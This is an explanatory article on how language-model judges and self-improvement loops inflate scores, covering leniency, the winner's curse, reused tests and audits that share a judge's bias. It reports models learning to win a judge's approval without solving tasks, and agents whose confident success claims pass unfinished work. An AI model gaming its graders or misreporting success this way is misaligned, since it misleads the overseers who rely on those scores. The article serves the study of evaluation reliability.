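# Can model-graded benchmarks be gamed, and can self-improvement loops confirm themselves?

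## How models grade models, and how a loop keeps what scores well

In a self-improvement loop, a program repeatedly proposes changes to an AI system, scores each changed version, and keeps or drops it based on the score. Developers use these loops to refine the instructions they give to a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text), to rewrite the software around the model, and to train new versions of it. The score comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, or from another language model that grades the answers. Either way, the score only approximates what the developer wants, such as working software or sound advice. It usually rises and falls with the quality of the results, but it can keep rising after the quality has stopped improving.

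Research on these loops is new. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that 74% had appeared in 2026. They identify the scorer as the weak point common to every branch of the field, because each loop relies on the assumption that an automatic signal can replace human judgment.

### Why models do the grading

A judge is a language model that grades the output of an AI system. The term also covers other learned scorers, such as reward models, which are trained on human preferences to score answers numerically. The name "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM for large language model) goes back to Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wanted to compare chatbots on open-ended requests, such as writing a travel blog post, which have no answer key. Older automatic measures,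 which count the words an answer shares with a reference answer, were of little use for this, and human graders were slow and expensive.

Human grading takes longer now that the tasks are harder. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, experts from the relevant occupation needed more than an hour on average to grade one comparison. At that rate, a loop that tries four candidates a round on 100 tasks for 20 rounds would need 8,000 comparisons, or roughly four years of full-time work by one expert.

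The other argument for using models as graders was their reported agreement with people. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes from 58 human graders and found that, excluding ties, OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with a human on 85% of comparisons, while two humans agreed with each other on 81%. With ties counted, those figures drop to 66% and 63%. GPT-4's agreement with humans was about 70% when the two chatbots were similar in quality and close to 100% when they were very unequal. In a self-improvement loop, the new version is usually a small edit of the old one, so the grader has to make the kind of comparison where agreement is lowest.

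Later agreement figures vary with what the judge has to check. The automated grader in *GDPval* agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks for AI agents, those figures were 96.2% and 99.8%, but the judge checked objective points such as computed values and required fields. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) found that model judges generally picked the same best system as the medical specialists but ranked the others differently. The two judges closest to the experts had average correlations with them of only 0.467 and 0.267, and a panel of several models did worse, at −0.067. The human labels that judges are compared with often merge several people's votes, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) reports that where the people disagreed,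 this merging often makes a model judge look as good as a human or better.

Even excellent agreement in these studies may not hold in a loop, because a loop produces answers tuned to score well with the judge, and the studies measured agreement on answers that nobody had tuned that way.

### The formats

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, while single scores can miss small differences and shift when the judge model changes. A rubric replaces the overall impression with a list of criteria, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that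 rubrics can differ from question to question, and that developers now use them as training rewards as well as for benchmarks in medicine and research replication.

Any of these formats can include a reference answer, a solution that the judge compares with the answers it is grading. In a small test by Zheng and colleagues on ten mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials under the ordinary prompt and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference. GPT-4 had written the reference itself, before it saw the answers to be graded. Some of its failures under the ordinary prompt therefore happened because the wrong answer misled it, not because it couldn't solve the problem. A judge without a reference answer is called a reference-free judge. It is the natural choice when no answer key exists, but its mistakes are hardest to catch in those cases.

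### What a pass rate conceals

Two numbers describe a judge that accepts or rejects answers. The true-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Take 100 answers, of which 20 are right and 80 are wrong, and a judge that accepts nearly all the right ones and 65% of the wrong ones:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
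|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Wrong answers | 52 | 28 | 80 |
| All answers | 71 | 29 | 100 |

The true-positive rate is 19/20, or 95%, and the false-positive rate is 52/80, or 65%. The judge passes 71% of the answers although only 20% are right, and nearly three quarters of those it passes are wrong. The example rounds off a real measurement. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen3 model answer 1,319 school mathematics problems in a format that left it little room to reason, then grade its own answers without a reference answer. Before any training against the judge, accuracy was 20.9% and the pass rate was 71.6%.

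In general, if *a* is the share of right answers,

pass rate = *a* × true-positive rate + (1 − *a*) × false-positive rate.

With the numbers in the table, the pass rate becomes 0.65 + 0.30*a*. The 0.30 is the difference between the two rates, and it measures how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones. It also determines how much accuracy must improve to raise the pass rate by a given amount. To raise the pass rate from 71% to 79% through better answers alone, a developer would have to turn about 27 of the 80 wrong answers into right ones. The pass rate would rise just as much with no new right answers if the wrong answers became a little more persuasive and the false-positive rate rose from 65% to 75%.

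### One turn of a loop

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, studied loops simple enough to follow step by step. The loops are meant to improve a written instruction that tells a small Qwen model how to do a task, such as sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. The version the loop currently keeps is called the incumbent.

1. *Propose.* The model receives the incumbent instruction, a description of the task and four examples of failure, and writes four new versions of the instruction.
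2. *Score.* The loop runs each new version on a finite set of test items, the selection set, and compares it with the incumbent on the same items. The measured gain is the share of items that the new version gets right minus the share that the incumbent gets right.
3. *Keep or drop.* If the best of the four has a measured gain above zero, it becomes the incumbent. Otherwise the old instruction stays. The next turn starts from whichever survived and, in most systems, uses the same selection set again.

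Only the items on which the two versions score differently affect the decision. On a selection set of 16 items, a candidate with eleven right answers replaces an incumbent with nine, and the loop logs a difference of two right answers as an improvement of 12.5 percentage points.

These loops check answers against a key, so they use no judge. Other loops use a judge to score, and they may change something other than an instruction, such as the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), the agent code that gives a model tools and memory and lets it act over many steps, the training data, or the judge itself. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) treats changes to the judge separately, because they put the scores from before and after on different scales. Scores can then rise solely because the grading became more generous.

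*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which the weights, training data and judge all changed together. The researchers started with Meta's Llama 2 70B and trained it on 3,200 examples of answering and 1,630 of grading. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them itself, awarding points for qualities such as relevance and clarity, up to a total of five. The best- and worst-scoring answers to a prompt formed a pair, and training on these pairs pushed the model toward the kind of answer it had scored highly. The newly trained model replaced the previous one without having to outperform it, then wrote and graded the answers for the next round. From the first version to the third, the win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on a public leaderboard, with GPT-4 as the grader, rose from 9.9% to 20.4%, but mathematics and logical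 reasoning did not improve.

### Development score and audit

A loop's development score is the score it uses to decide what to keep. An audit is a measurement of the claimed gain that played no part in those decisions. For example, Hu and Tang set aside 600 items per task that the loop never used to choose anything, and Zhou checked final answers against a key withheld from the judge.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng call for an audit with held-out items, which nobody has used to choose, tune or train anything in the loop, and a grader that does not share the development judge's systematic errors. New questions graded by the development judge meet only the first condition. If that judge overrates confident prose, the audit will too. Switching to a judge from another company may not be enough either, since models from different families can make the same systematic errors.

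### What counts as a self-confirming loop

A loop is self-confirming over a stretch of rounds if its own score rises while the quality that score stands for stays level or falls. Chen, Zhu and Zheng write the development score as *r* = *u* + *e*, where *u* is true quality and *e* is an error, so all of the reported progress in a self-confirming loop is growth in *e*. In the example of the 100 answers, the loop would be self-confirming if the pass rate climbed from 71% to 91% while the number of right answers stayed at 20. The definition excludes a loop whose score rises by 20 points while true quality rises by five, because quality did improve, although by less than the score suggests.

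The definition covers errors from any source, including lucky scores, a judge's mistakes and gains that don't carry over to tasks outside the loop. Chen, Wang and Qu use the phrase more narrowly, for loops in which the model that produces the answers and the model that grades them share weights and so tend to make the same mistakes. The broader definition also includes a loop that has an answer key and no judge, if its score rises but its quality does not. Both definitions are related to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to quality once it becomes the target.

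Three other situations look similar from outside. The first is a noisy benchmark, which scores a system above or below its true level by chance. For a fixed system, those errors average out over enough fresh questions. Noise creates false progress only when something selects on it, as a loop does when it keeps a version that scored high by chance.

Leaked test questions are a different fault from a loop that confirms itself. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes benchmark contamination as test items entering a model's training data, which raises the score above the model's real ability. This can happen in one ordinary training run, without a loop. A loop can also confirm itself on questions that no model has trained on, if its judge accepts a growing share of wrong answers. The two faults can occur together, and training a loop on its own selection set makes both more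 likely.

Some loops make real but slow progress. The development score may rise by only a point a round and look less impressive than a false gain, but the audit score rises with it. This can happen even when a model grades itself. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen 2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A frozen copy of the same model acted as the judge, and a conventional program checked the arithmetic separately. They tried four wordings of the judge's instructions. Under the most explicit one, the model improved by about 20% over its starting point, much as it did when the checking program supplied the reward. Under the other three, the model learned to win the judge's approval without solving the puzzle, and the judge's scores diverged from the program's. Self-grading alone was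 therefore not enough to make the loop self-confirming. On this puzzle, the outcome depended on a few lines of instructions to the judge, and the separate check was needed to identify the wording that worked.

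## Theory: why the selected score overstates the gain

The gain that a self-improvement loop reports can exceed the gain its users will see for three reasons. The test items may have happened to suit the new version, the judge may have graded it too generously, or the improvement may be real but confined to the loop's own tasks. *Keep or Roll Back?* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) separates such causes for loops that train robot arms and self-driving software. It defines the judge error as the reported gain minus the true gain on the loop's own data, and the transfer gap as that true gain minus the true gain under conditions hidden from the loop.

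When the loop's data are a small set of test items, it helps to split off another part. Even with a perfect grader, a version can do better on those items than on other questions of the same kind. This luck is the selection noise. Measuring it takes one more figure, the true gain over all questions of that kind. An invented example shows the accounting:

| Who measures the gain, and on what | Gain in points | Drop from the row above |
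|---|---|---|
| The loop's judge, on the selection set | 12 | |
| A perfect grader, on the selection set | 9 | 3 (judge error) |
| A perfect grader, on all questions of the same kind | 4 | 5 (selection noise) |
| A perfect grader, under the conditions of use | 1 | 3 (transfer gap) |

The loop's reported gain is 12 points, but its actual gain is 1. The drops between successive figures add up to the 11-point overstatement because the middle figures cancel. This is true of any loop, and any of the drops can be negative. Predicting the size of each drop requires assumptions, some of which fail in real loops.

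### Selection noise when nothing improves

Chen and colleagues, in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, isolate selection noise with a "null loop", in which every proposal has the same true quality as the starting version. The loop scores the starting version and then a series of proposals on a fixed test, and it keeps a proposal whenever it scores higher than the current version. The scores differ only by random errors, which are independent, follow the same distribution and never tie.

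Because the loop always keeps the higher score, the incumbent is the luckiest version so far. The first proposal wins if it is the luckier of two, which happens half the time. The second has to be the luckiest of three, a chance of 1/3, and the ninety-ninth has to be the luckiest of 100. The expected number of accepted changes among 99 proposals is therefore

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2.

For 1,000 proposals it is only 6.5. The log of such a loop would show frequent improvements early and rarer ones later, much like the log of a loop with real but diminishing returns.

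The loop ends with the version that has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the highest of 100 lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The starting version lies at the mean on average, since nobody chose it for its score, so the expected false gain is 2.51 standard deviations. On a test of *n* questions, the score of a version with accuracy *a* has a standard deviation of √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*). With 100 questions and 50% accuracy, this is √(0.25/100), or 5 points, so the expected false gain is about 12.5 points. Similarly, if 100 people answer 100 true-or-false questions by tossing coins, the best of them will get about 62 or 63 right, and about 50 on the next test.

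Using four times as many questions would halve the false gain. Trying ten times as many proposals would raise it only from 12.5 to about 16 points. Whether the loop tries the proposals one at a time or in batches makes no difference, because the false gain depends on the number of versions scored. An audit of the final version would show no gain on average, provided the audit's own errors average zero for every version the loop might select.

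Independence is the assumption least likely to hold. Candidates in a real loop are edits of one another and face the same items, so they tend to be lucky or unlucky together. Luck that all versions share moves every score equally and can't change which one is highest. If every pair of scores has a correlation of *r*, the false gain shrinks by a factor of √(1 − *r*), so a correlation of 0.75 would cut the 12.5 points to about 6. With perfect correlation, the loop would accept no candidates. A test of 100 questions also produces ties, which leave the incumbent in place. For reasons like these, Chen and colleagues treat the null loop as a reference point, not a limit. Real loops can also produce a larger false gain than the null loop, for instance if the proposer adapts to the test.

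### The winner's curse when proposals differ

In most loops the proposals do differ in quality, and what matters is how much of the winner's lead is real. Hu and Tang model a single round in which a loop writes *K* new versions and scores them on the same items. Each version has a true effect, which is its true gain over the incumbent, and these effects follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *s*. Each measured gain is the true effect plus two errors. All the versions share the first error, because they are compared with the same incumbent on the same items. The second is specific to each version and has standard deviation *e*.

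The shared error doesn't affect which candidate wins. Relative to the round's average, the measured gains have a standard deviation of √(*s*² + *e*²), since the variances of independent quantities add up. The best of *K* lies *κ* standard deviations above that average, where *κ* is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. True differences account for a share *h*² = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²) of the measured variance, and under the normal model the same share of the winner's lead is real. The remainder is the winner's curse:

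expected overstatement = (1 − *h*²) × *κ* × √(*s*² + *e*²).

On newly drawn test items the shared error averages zero and adds nothing to this.

Suppose a loop writes four versions, with a true spread *s* of 3 points and measurement noise *e* of 4. A 50-item test has that much noise if any two candidates differ on 16% of the items, with one right and the other wrong. The measured spread is then 5 points, and *h*² is 9/25, or 0.36. On average, the winner appears to be 5.2 points better than the round's average but is actually 1.9 points better, an overstatement of 3.3 points. If the average proposal makes the system 4 points worse, the winner will score about 1 point above the incumbent but actually be about 2 points worse.

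The formula describes the winner before the loop accepts or rejects it. Accepting it only if its measured gain is positive selects on luck a second time. Suppose a candidate is truly 4 points worse than the incumbent and is measured with a noise of 4 points. The loop accepts it only if the error exceeds +4 points, which happens about 16% of the time. Errors that large average 1.53 times the noise, or about 6 points, so when the candidate is accepted, its measured gain averages about 2 points even though it makes the system 4 points worse.

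Hu and Tang also describe a loop in which true quality steadily falls even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. The loop draws new test items every round, and all its proposals do the same amount of harm. It accepts a change only when the measured gain is positive, which happens when error inflates the top proposal's score by more than the harm lowers it.

If each proposed change does 4 points of harm, the noise is 4 points and the loop tries one candidate per round, it accepts a change in 16% of rounds and loses about 0.6 points a round on average. If it tries four candidates with independent errors, it accepts the luckiest one in half of the rounds and loses 2 points a round, so trying more candidates speeds up the decline. The loop is self-confirming in the strict sense, even though it uses no judge and its answer key is correct. The decline continues at this rate only while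 the proposals stay equally harmful, and a larger test slows it.

The model's assumption of a normal distribution is a weak point. In Hu and Tang's own runs, a rewrite occasionally ruined the instruction. Such failures widen the spread of true effects but never win a round, so the formula attributes too much of the winner's lead to real quality and underestimates the winner's curse.

### What reusing the test adds

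The derivation also assumes new test items in every round, but most loops reuse the same ones. Reuse has two opposing effects. The first is that the loop accepts fewer proposals. An incumbent that won partly by luck keeps its inflated score as long as the items stay the same, and later candidates have to beat that score. Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. The null loop accepts about 4 of 99 proposals on a reused test, but would accept about half if it rescored both versions on new items for every comparison. Lock-in can block harmful changes, and also real improvements that are smaller than the incumbent's gain from luck.

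There is also an opposite effect, because each score reveals something about the test that later proposals can exploit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues point out in *The Reusable Holdout* that the usual methods for drawing valid conclusions from data assume a procedure chosen before anyone examines the data. In practice, analysts choose each new analysis based on earlier results.

Without such feedback, a test can reliably score a very large number of versions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) starts with *k* versions that all exist before any is scored. For one version, the probability that its score on *n* questions is off by more than *ε* is at most 2·exp(−2*ε*²*n*). The probability that any of the *k* scores is off by that much is at most *k* times this bound. Solving for *ε* shows that the largest likely error grows as √(log *k*/*n*), so it increases very slowly with *k*. On a test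 of 1,000 questions, with 95% confidence, all scores are within 6.4 points of their true values for 100 versions and within 8.0 points for 10,000.

This reasoning fails when the choice of a version depends on earlier scores, because the version is then no longer independent of the test. Blum and Hardt demonstrate the failure with an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers to a test of two-choice questions.
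2. Keep the lists that score at least 50%, which is about half of them.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the lists kept.

On these questions, each list that survives agrees with the answer key slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With *n* = 1,000 questions and *k* = 400 submissions, the combined list scores about 64%, while the best single list would score about 55%. On new questions, both would be right half the time. In general, the false gain from this attack grows as √(*k*/*n*), while for versions fixed in advance it grows as √(log *k*/*n*).

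The attack is close to the worst that can happen. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, proves this by counting. A test of *n* questions can return *n* + 1 different scores, so *k* rounds of feedback can lead to at most (*n* + 1)^*k* different versions. The earlier bound applies if all of these are treated as fixed in advance, with *k*·log(*n* + 1) in place of log *k*. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of queries that a data set of *n* samples can answer reliably is exponential in *n* when the queries are fixed in advance, but only linear when each depends on earlier answers.

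A loop that runs 100 rounds on 100 items therefore has no useful guarantee. Real benchmarks have been more reliable than this suggests. When researchers rebuilt the test sets of two popular image benchmarks, all models scored lower on the new items, but the models that did better on the old set generally did better on the new one too. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* offers two partial explanations. Real models give similar answers, so there are far fewer distinct versions than the counting argument allows for. Researchers also tend to care only whether a model beats the previous best, which limits what they learn from the test.

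Blum and Hardt proved an error bound for a leaderboard that shows a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin. A margin of 5 points, for example, allows at most about 20 improvements between 0% and 100%, which limits how many different sequences of scores the leaderboard can show. As a result, the error in the best reported score grows no faster than roughly (log *k*/*n*)^(1/3), whatever the participants do.

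A loop that accepts only clear improvements, and gives its proposer no other information, has similar protection. But Hu and Tang's basic loop accepts any positive difference, and in their exploratory runs the proposer also saw failed items from the selection set. The bounds assume that the proposer sees only scores. If it also sees the questions, it can tailor instructions to them, and the theory puts no comparable limit on how far the score can then overstate the gain.

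### Judge error and its ceiling

More test items reduce selection noise but not the mistakes that a judge makes consistently. Zhou derives the size of those mistakes by subtracting the share of right answers, *a*, from both sides of the pass rate formula given earlier. With TPR and FPR standing for the true-positive and false-positive rates, the result is

pass rate − *a* = (1 − *a*) × FPR − *a* × (1 − TPR).

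The gap between the pass rate and accuracy is the share of answers that are wrong but accepted, minus the share that are right but rejected. In the earlier example of 100 answers, the judge accepted 52 wrong ones and rejected 1 right one, so the pass rate of 71% was 51 points higher than the accuracy of 20%.

The judge error in a reported gain is the change in the gap between the judge's score and the true score, so a constant gap cancels when the loop compares two versions. The gap can grow even if the judge never changes, because more persuasive wrong answers raise the judge's false-positive rate.

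The false-positive rate can't exceed 100%, and rejecting right answers only makes the gap smaller, so the gap is at most 1 − *a*. That is 80 points at 20% accuracy and 10 points at 90%. Self-improvement loops are therefore most vulnerable to inflated scores on tasks where the system usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers have most reason to improve it.

The ceiling follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every judge that accepts or rejects answers, but it shows only how large the error could be. The error was more than half the ceiling in some of Zhou's training runs and less than half in others. A loop that makes the answers worse also raises the ceiling. When a judge scores essays or advice from 1 to 10, there may be no agreed measure of accuracy to subtract, and then the ceiling has no clear meaning.

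### Why voting fails among similar judges

Zhou argues against trying to fix this by using several judges in the hope that their mistakes differ. The argument assumes that reference-free judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, that each is at least as likely to accept a more plausible wrong answer as a less plausible one, and that they otherwise err independently. The independence assumption favors the panel, because any further tendency to err together would make a unanimous mistake more likely.

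Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible and half don't. Each of three judges accepts 90% of the plausible ones and 10% of the others. Then a loop learns to make all of its wrong answers plausible. The table shows how many wrong answers get through:

| Rule for accepting an answer | Half of the wrong answers plausible | All of them plausible |
|---|---|---|
| One judge accepts | 50% | 90% |
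| At least two of three accept | 50% | 97% |
| All three accept | 37% | 73% |

At the start, a unanimous vote of the three judges accepts 37% of the wrong answers, because the judges tend to accept the same ones. If their errors were independent, it would accept only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. A majority vote is no better than a single judge at the start, and it is worse once the loop has adapted.

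Zhou proves the general version for any voting rule under which an extra vote to accept never turns an acceptance into a rejection. The chance that such a panel accepts a wrong answer can't fall as the answer becomes more plausible, and it approaches certainty when every judge's chance of accepting the answer does. This remains true if the panel counts votes differently or requires more votes to accept.

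The argument depends on the judges sharing a blind spot. Suppose one of the three is replaced by a check that runs the submitted program and accepts only 5% of the plausible wrong answers. A rule requiring all three to accept now lets through about 4%, but a majority vote still lets through 82%, because the other two judges can outvote the check. A judge with different weaknesses therefore helps only if the rule gives it something close to a veto. Requiring all three to accept also rejects more right answers. If each judge accepts 95% of right answers and their errors are independent, all three will accept only 86% of them. How far real judges share a blind spot has to be measured. Zhou found that judges from different companies accepted the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

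### Judges that answer first

A judge can avoid the ceiling of 1 − *a* by solving the problem itself. In the procedure that Zhou analyzes, the judge answers the question without using the candidate answer, and accepts the candidate only if the two answers match exactly. It can accept a wrong answer only if it gave the same wrong answer itself, so its false-positive rate is at most 1 − *b*, where *b* is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the candidate got wrong.

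Substituting this into the identity limits the gap to (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). For a system with 20% accuracy (*a*) and a judge that solves 93% of the questions the system misses (*b*), the limit is 0.8 × 0.07, or 5.6 percentage points, instead of 80. Making the answers more persuasive doesn't help the loop, because persuasion can't change an answer the judge has already given. The loop could still learn to produce the judge's own wrong answers, but that would raise the gap only as far as the limit.

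The limit also tests whether a judge works independently. If the judge's false-positive rate exceeds 1 − *b*, the candidate answer must have influenced the verdict. When Zhou only told a judge to recompute the solution before scoring, the judge still accepted about ten times as many wrong answers as the limit allows.

The protection is limited by the judge's own ability, so a judge with 30% accuracy can still have a false-positive rate as high as 70%. Accuracy on the whole test is also the wrong figure for *b*, because the questions the system gets wrong are often the hard ones, and a judge that solves 93% of all questions may solve far fewer of those. Two copies of the same model are especially likely to miss the same questions and give the same wrong answers. The procedure also needs answers that a program can compare exactly, which rules out most open-ended work.

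### When the audit shares the judge's bias

An audit on held-out items removes the effect of luck on the selection set, but its grader may favor the same faulty answers as the loop's judge. Chen and colleagues model the judge's error as random noise plus a systematic bias *b* (no longer the judge's accuracy), such as a tendency to score long answers higher. The audit grader's error is *λb* plus its own noise, where *λ* measures how much of the bias the two graders share. At *λ* = 0 their systematic errors are unrelated, and at *λ* = 1 the audit grader has all of the judge's bias.

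The audited gain is the final version's audit score minus the starting version's. If the audit's own noise averages zero for every version the loop could select, the noise drops out of the expected difference, which leaves

audited gain = true gain + *λ* × (growth in *b*).

Suppose a self-improvement loop raises a model's true score by 2 points while the judge's bias in the model's favor grows by 10. Ignoring selection noise, the measured gain will be 12 points. An audit on new questions will show a gain of 2 points if its grader shares none of the judge's bias, 7 if it shares half, and 12 if the grader is the same judge.

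A reported gain of 12 points and an audited gain of 7 are equally consistent with a true gain of 2, if the audit model shares half of the bias, and a true gain of 7, if it shares none. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of *λ* from a grader whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that checks the property in question or a panel of experts with measured agreement. Choosing an audit model from another company doesn't determine *λ*, and even the same model can share less of the bias when given a different prompt.

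A single *λ* is a simplification, because the shared fraction depends on which weakness the loop has exploited. Two graders may both reward length but differ completely on tone. If the audit grader penalizes what the judge rewards, *λ* is negative and the audit understates the gain. The result also requires both graders to score on the same scale. If they only rank versions in the same order, the difference between their gains has no clear meaning.

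### The transfer gap

The transfer gap would remain even with a perfect grader and an unlimited supply of questions like the loop's own to rule out luck, because a change rarely helps all tasks equally. Suppose a new version of a coding agent succeeds 10 points more often on Python tasks and 5 points less often on Java tasks. If the loop's tasks are 80% Python and 20% Java, the true gain on those tasks is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5, or 7 points. For a user whose work is 20% Python and 80% Java, the change is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 5, a loss of 2 points. The transfer gap is the difference, 9 points.

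In this example, a developer who knew the user's mix of tasks could predict the loss by reweighting the loop's results to match that mix. This works only if the results for each type of task are the same in use as in the loop. It fails for conditions the loop never included, such as a programming language missing from its tasks or, in the driving loops of Huang and colleagues, an unfamiliar city. The bounds on reused tests don't cover these conditions either, because they apply to new questions from the same source. Huang and colleagues point out that a judge given only the loop's data can't detect the transfer gap, however accurate it is.

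## Tests of judges: leniency and sycophancy

The size of the judge error depends largely on how many wrong answers a judge accepts, which has to be measured because theory can't predict it. Researchers give judges a fixed set of answers and compare the verdicts with human labels or an answer key. These tests have found two common faults. Leniency is a judge's tendency to accept answers it should reject. Sycophancy is its tendency to agree with what someone asserts or suggests, regardless of merit.

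### Accepting wrong answers

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen language models wrote comments to help the students fix their mistakes, and then judged every comment as valid or invalid. Human experts labeled all the comments from six of the models. They marked a comment invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that wasn't in the program.

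Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid comments but also more than 75% of the invalid ones. Ordinary accuracy figures don't show this leniency, because only about 7.5% of the comments were invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would have been right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much stricter. It rejected 53.5% of the invalid comments but accepted only 83.8% of the valid ones, the lowest share of any judge.

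Leniency on this scale also makes real progress hard to see. With a true-positive rate of 96% and a false-positive rate of 75%, the pass rate is 0.75 + 0.21*a*, where *a* is the share of valid comments. If a model improved from 80% valid comments to 90%, its pass rate would rise only from 91.8% to 93.9%.

Majority voting reduced the judges' errors but left them too lenient. The largest error in estimating a model's share of valid comments fell from 17.6% for the worst single judge to 14.8% for the majority, and to 4.8% once the researchers had recovered most of the missing verdicts. The majority still rejected only 19.2% of the invalid comments, because most of the judges tended to accept them. Jain and colleagues did better by rejecting a comment whenever at least four judges objected. This rule accepted 95.5% of the valid comments but still caught only 30.9% of the invalid ones, and they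 needed the human labels to choose the threshold of four.

In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency in newer judges on a different kind of task. They collected 1,019 runs in which AI agents tried to complete jobs on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labeled each run as a success or a failure, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Then 27 judges gave their own verdicts based on the agent's reasoning and actions at every step and the last five screenshots.

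The most accurate judge, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one across all judges, and about two to one among the strongest. Part of this imbalance arose because 57% of the runs were failures, which gave the judges more chances to accept wrongly. Adjusting for this lowers the overall ratio to about 2.3 to one. A few judges made wrong rejections more often than wrong acceptances. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, rejected 19% of the successful runs and accepted 13% of the failed ones.

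The judges' most common mistake was passing unfinished tasks, which made up two thirds of all errors. Sun and colleagues traced it to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved their accuracy by less than half a point, while removing the text of the agent's reasoning and actions lowered it by 7.2 points and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. A failed run that ends with a confident claim of success is therefore likely to pass, although the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of that claim, because the same text also tells the judge what the agent did. Removing the reasoning alone lowered accuracy by only 1.8 points.

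Judges that give scores instead of verdicts can be lenient too. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 gave the top score of 5 to more than half of the answers. An answer that already has the top score can't be rated higher, even if a loop improves it.

### How the prompt changes leniency

The same model can be more or less lenient depending on its instructions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested 60 judge designs, covering every combination of ten models, three prompts of increasing detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge received the correct answers and marked 600 answers by Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions. The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and no design scored below 92.7%.

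The designs differed much more in the kind of mistakes they made than in accuracy. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors that are wrong acceptances, which is not the same as the false-positive rate. This share was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the most detailed one. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts, so the shortest prompt would give roughly 17 wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections, and the most detailed one 11 and 10. A developer who looked only at accuracy would hardly have noticed the difference. Reasoning effort had no clear effect on accuracy or leniency.

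The choice of model mattered even more. On 124 borderline items, Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were all wrong acceptances and GPT-5.5's were all wrong rejections. These results rest on few errors. An item was borderline if at least 90% of the 60 designs, but not all of them, gave the same verdict, which the researchers then treated as correct. At most six designs could therefore be wrong on any item, so the designs made no more than about 12 errors each on average. This method also counts a mistake shared by nearly all the designs as a correct verdict, so the true accuracy may be lower than 96.5%. Gemini 3.7 Flash was also grading answers from a model by the same company, so a preference for related models may explain some of its leniency.

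*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small open models as judges of mathematics, science and general reasoning, again with the correct answers supplied. Instructing the judges to adopt one of six personas, including a strict one and a lenient one, changed the accuracy of the top judges by no more than 0.55%. But accuracy can stay the same while a judge makes fewer wrong rejections and more wrong acceptances, as the 60 designs show.

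In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) examined the worked examples that developers put in a judge's prompt to show it how to decide. Their judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, compared answers to questions about short videos with reference answers. They changed only the four worked examples and kept the answers the same. Two people labeled 200 answers from each of two datasets, and another language model settled their disagreements.

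| Verdicts in the four examples | Judge's acceptance rate, first dataset (humans: 56.5%) | Judge's acceptance rate, second dataset (humans: 63.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptance, three rejections | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two sets of examples) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three acceptances, one rejection | 86.0% | 83.0% |

Examples skewed toward acceptance raised the judge's acceptance rate 20 to 30 points above the human rate. On the first dataset, the judge accepted 66 of the 87 wrong answers after seeing those examples and 33 after seeing mostly rejections. Examples skewed toward rejection didn't push the acceptance rate below the human rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge already leaned toward accepting, a tendency that the extra acceptances reinforced and the rejections had to overcome.

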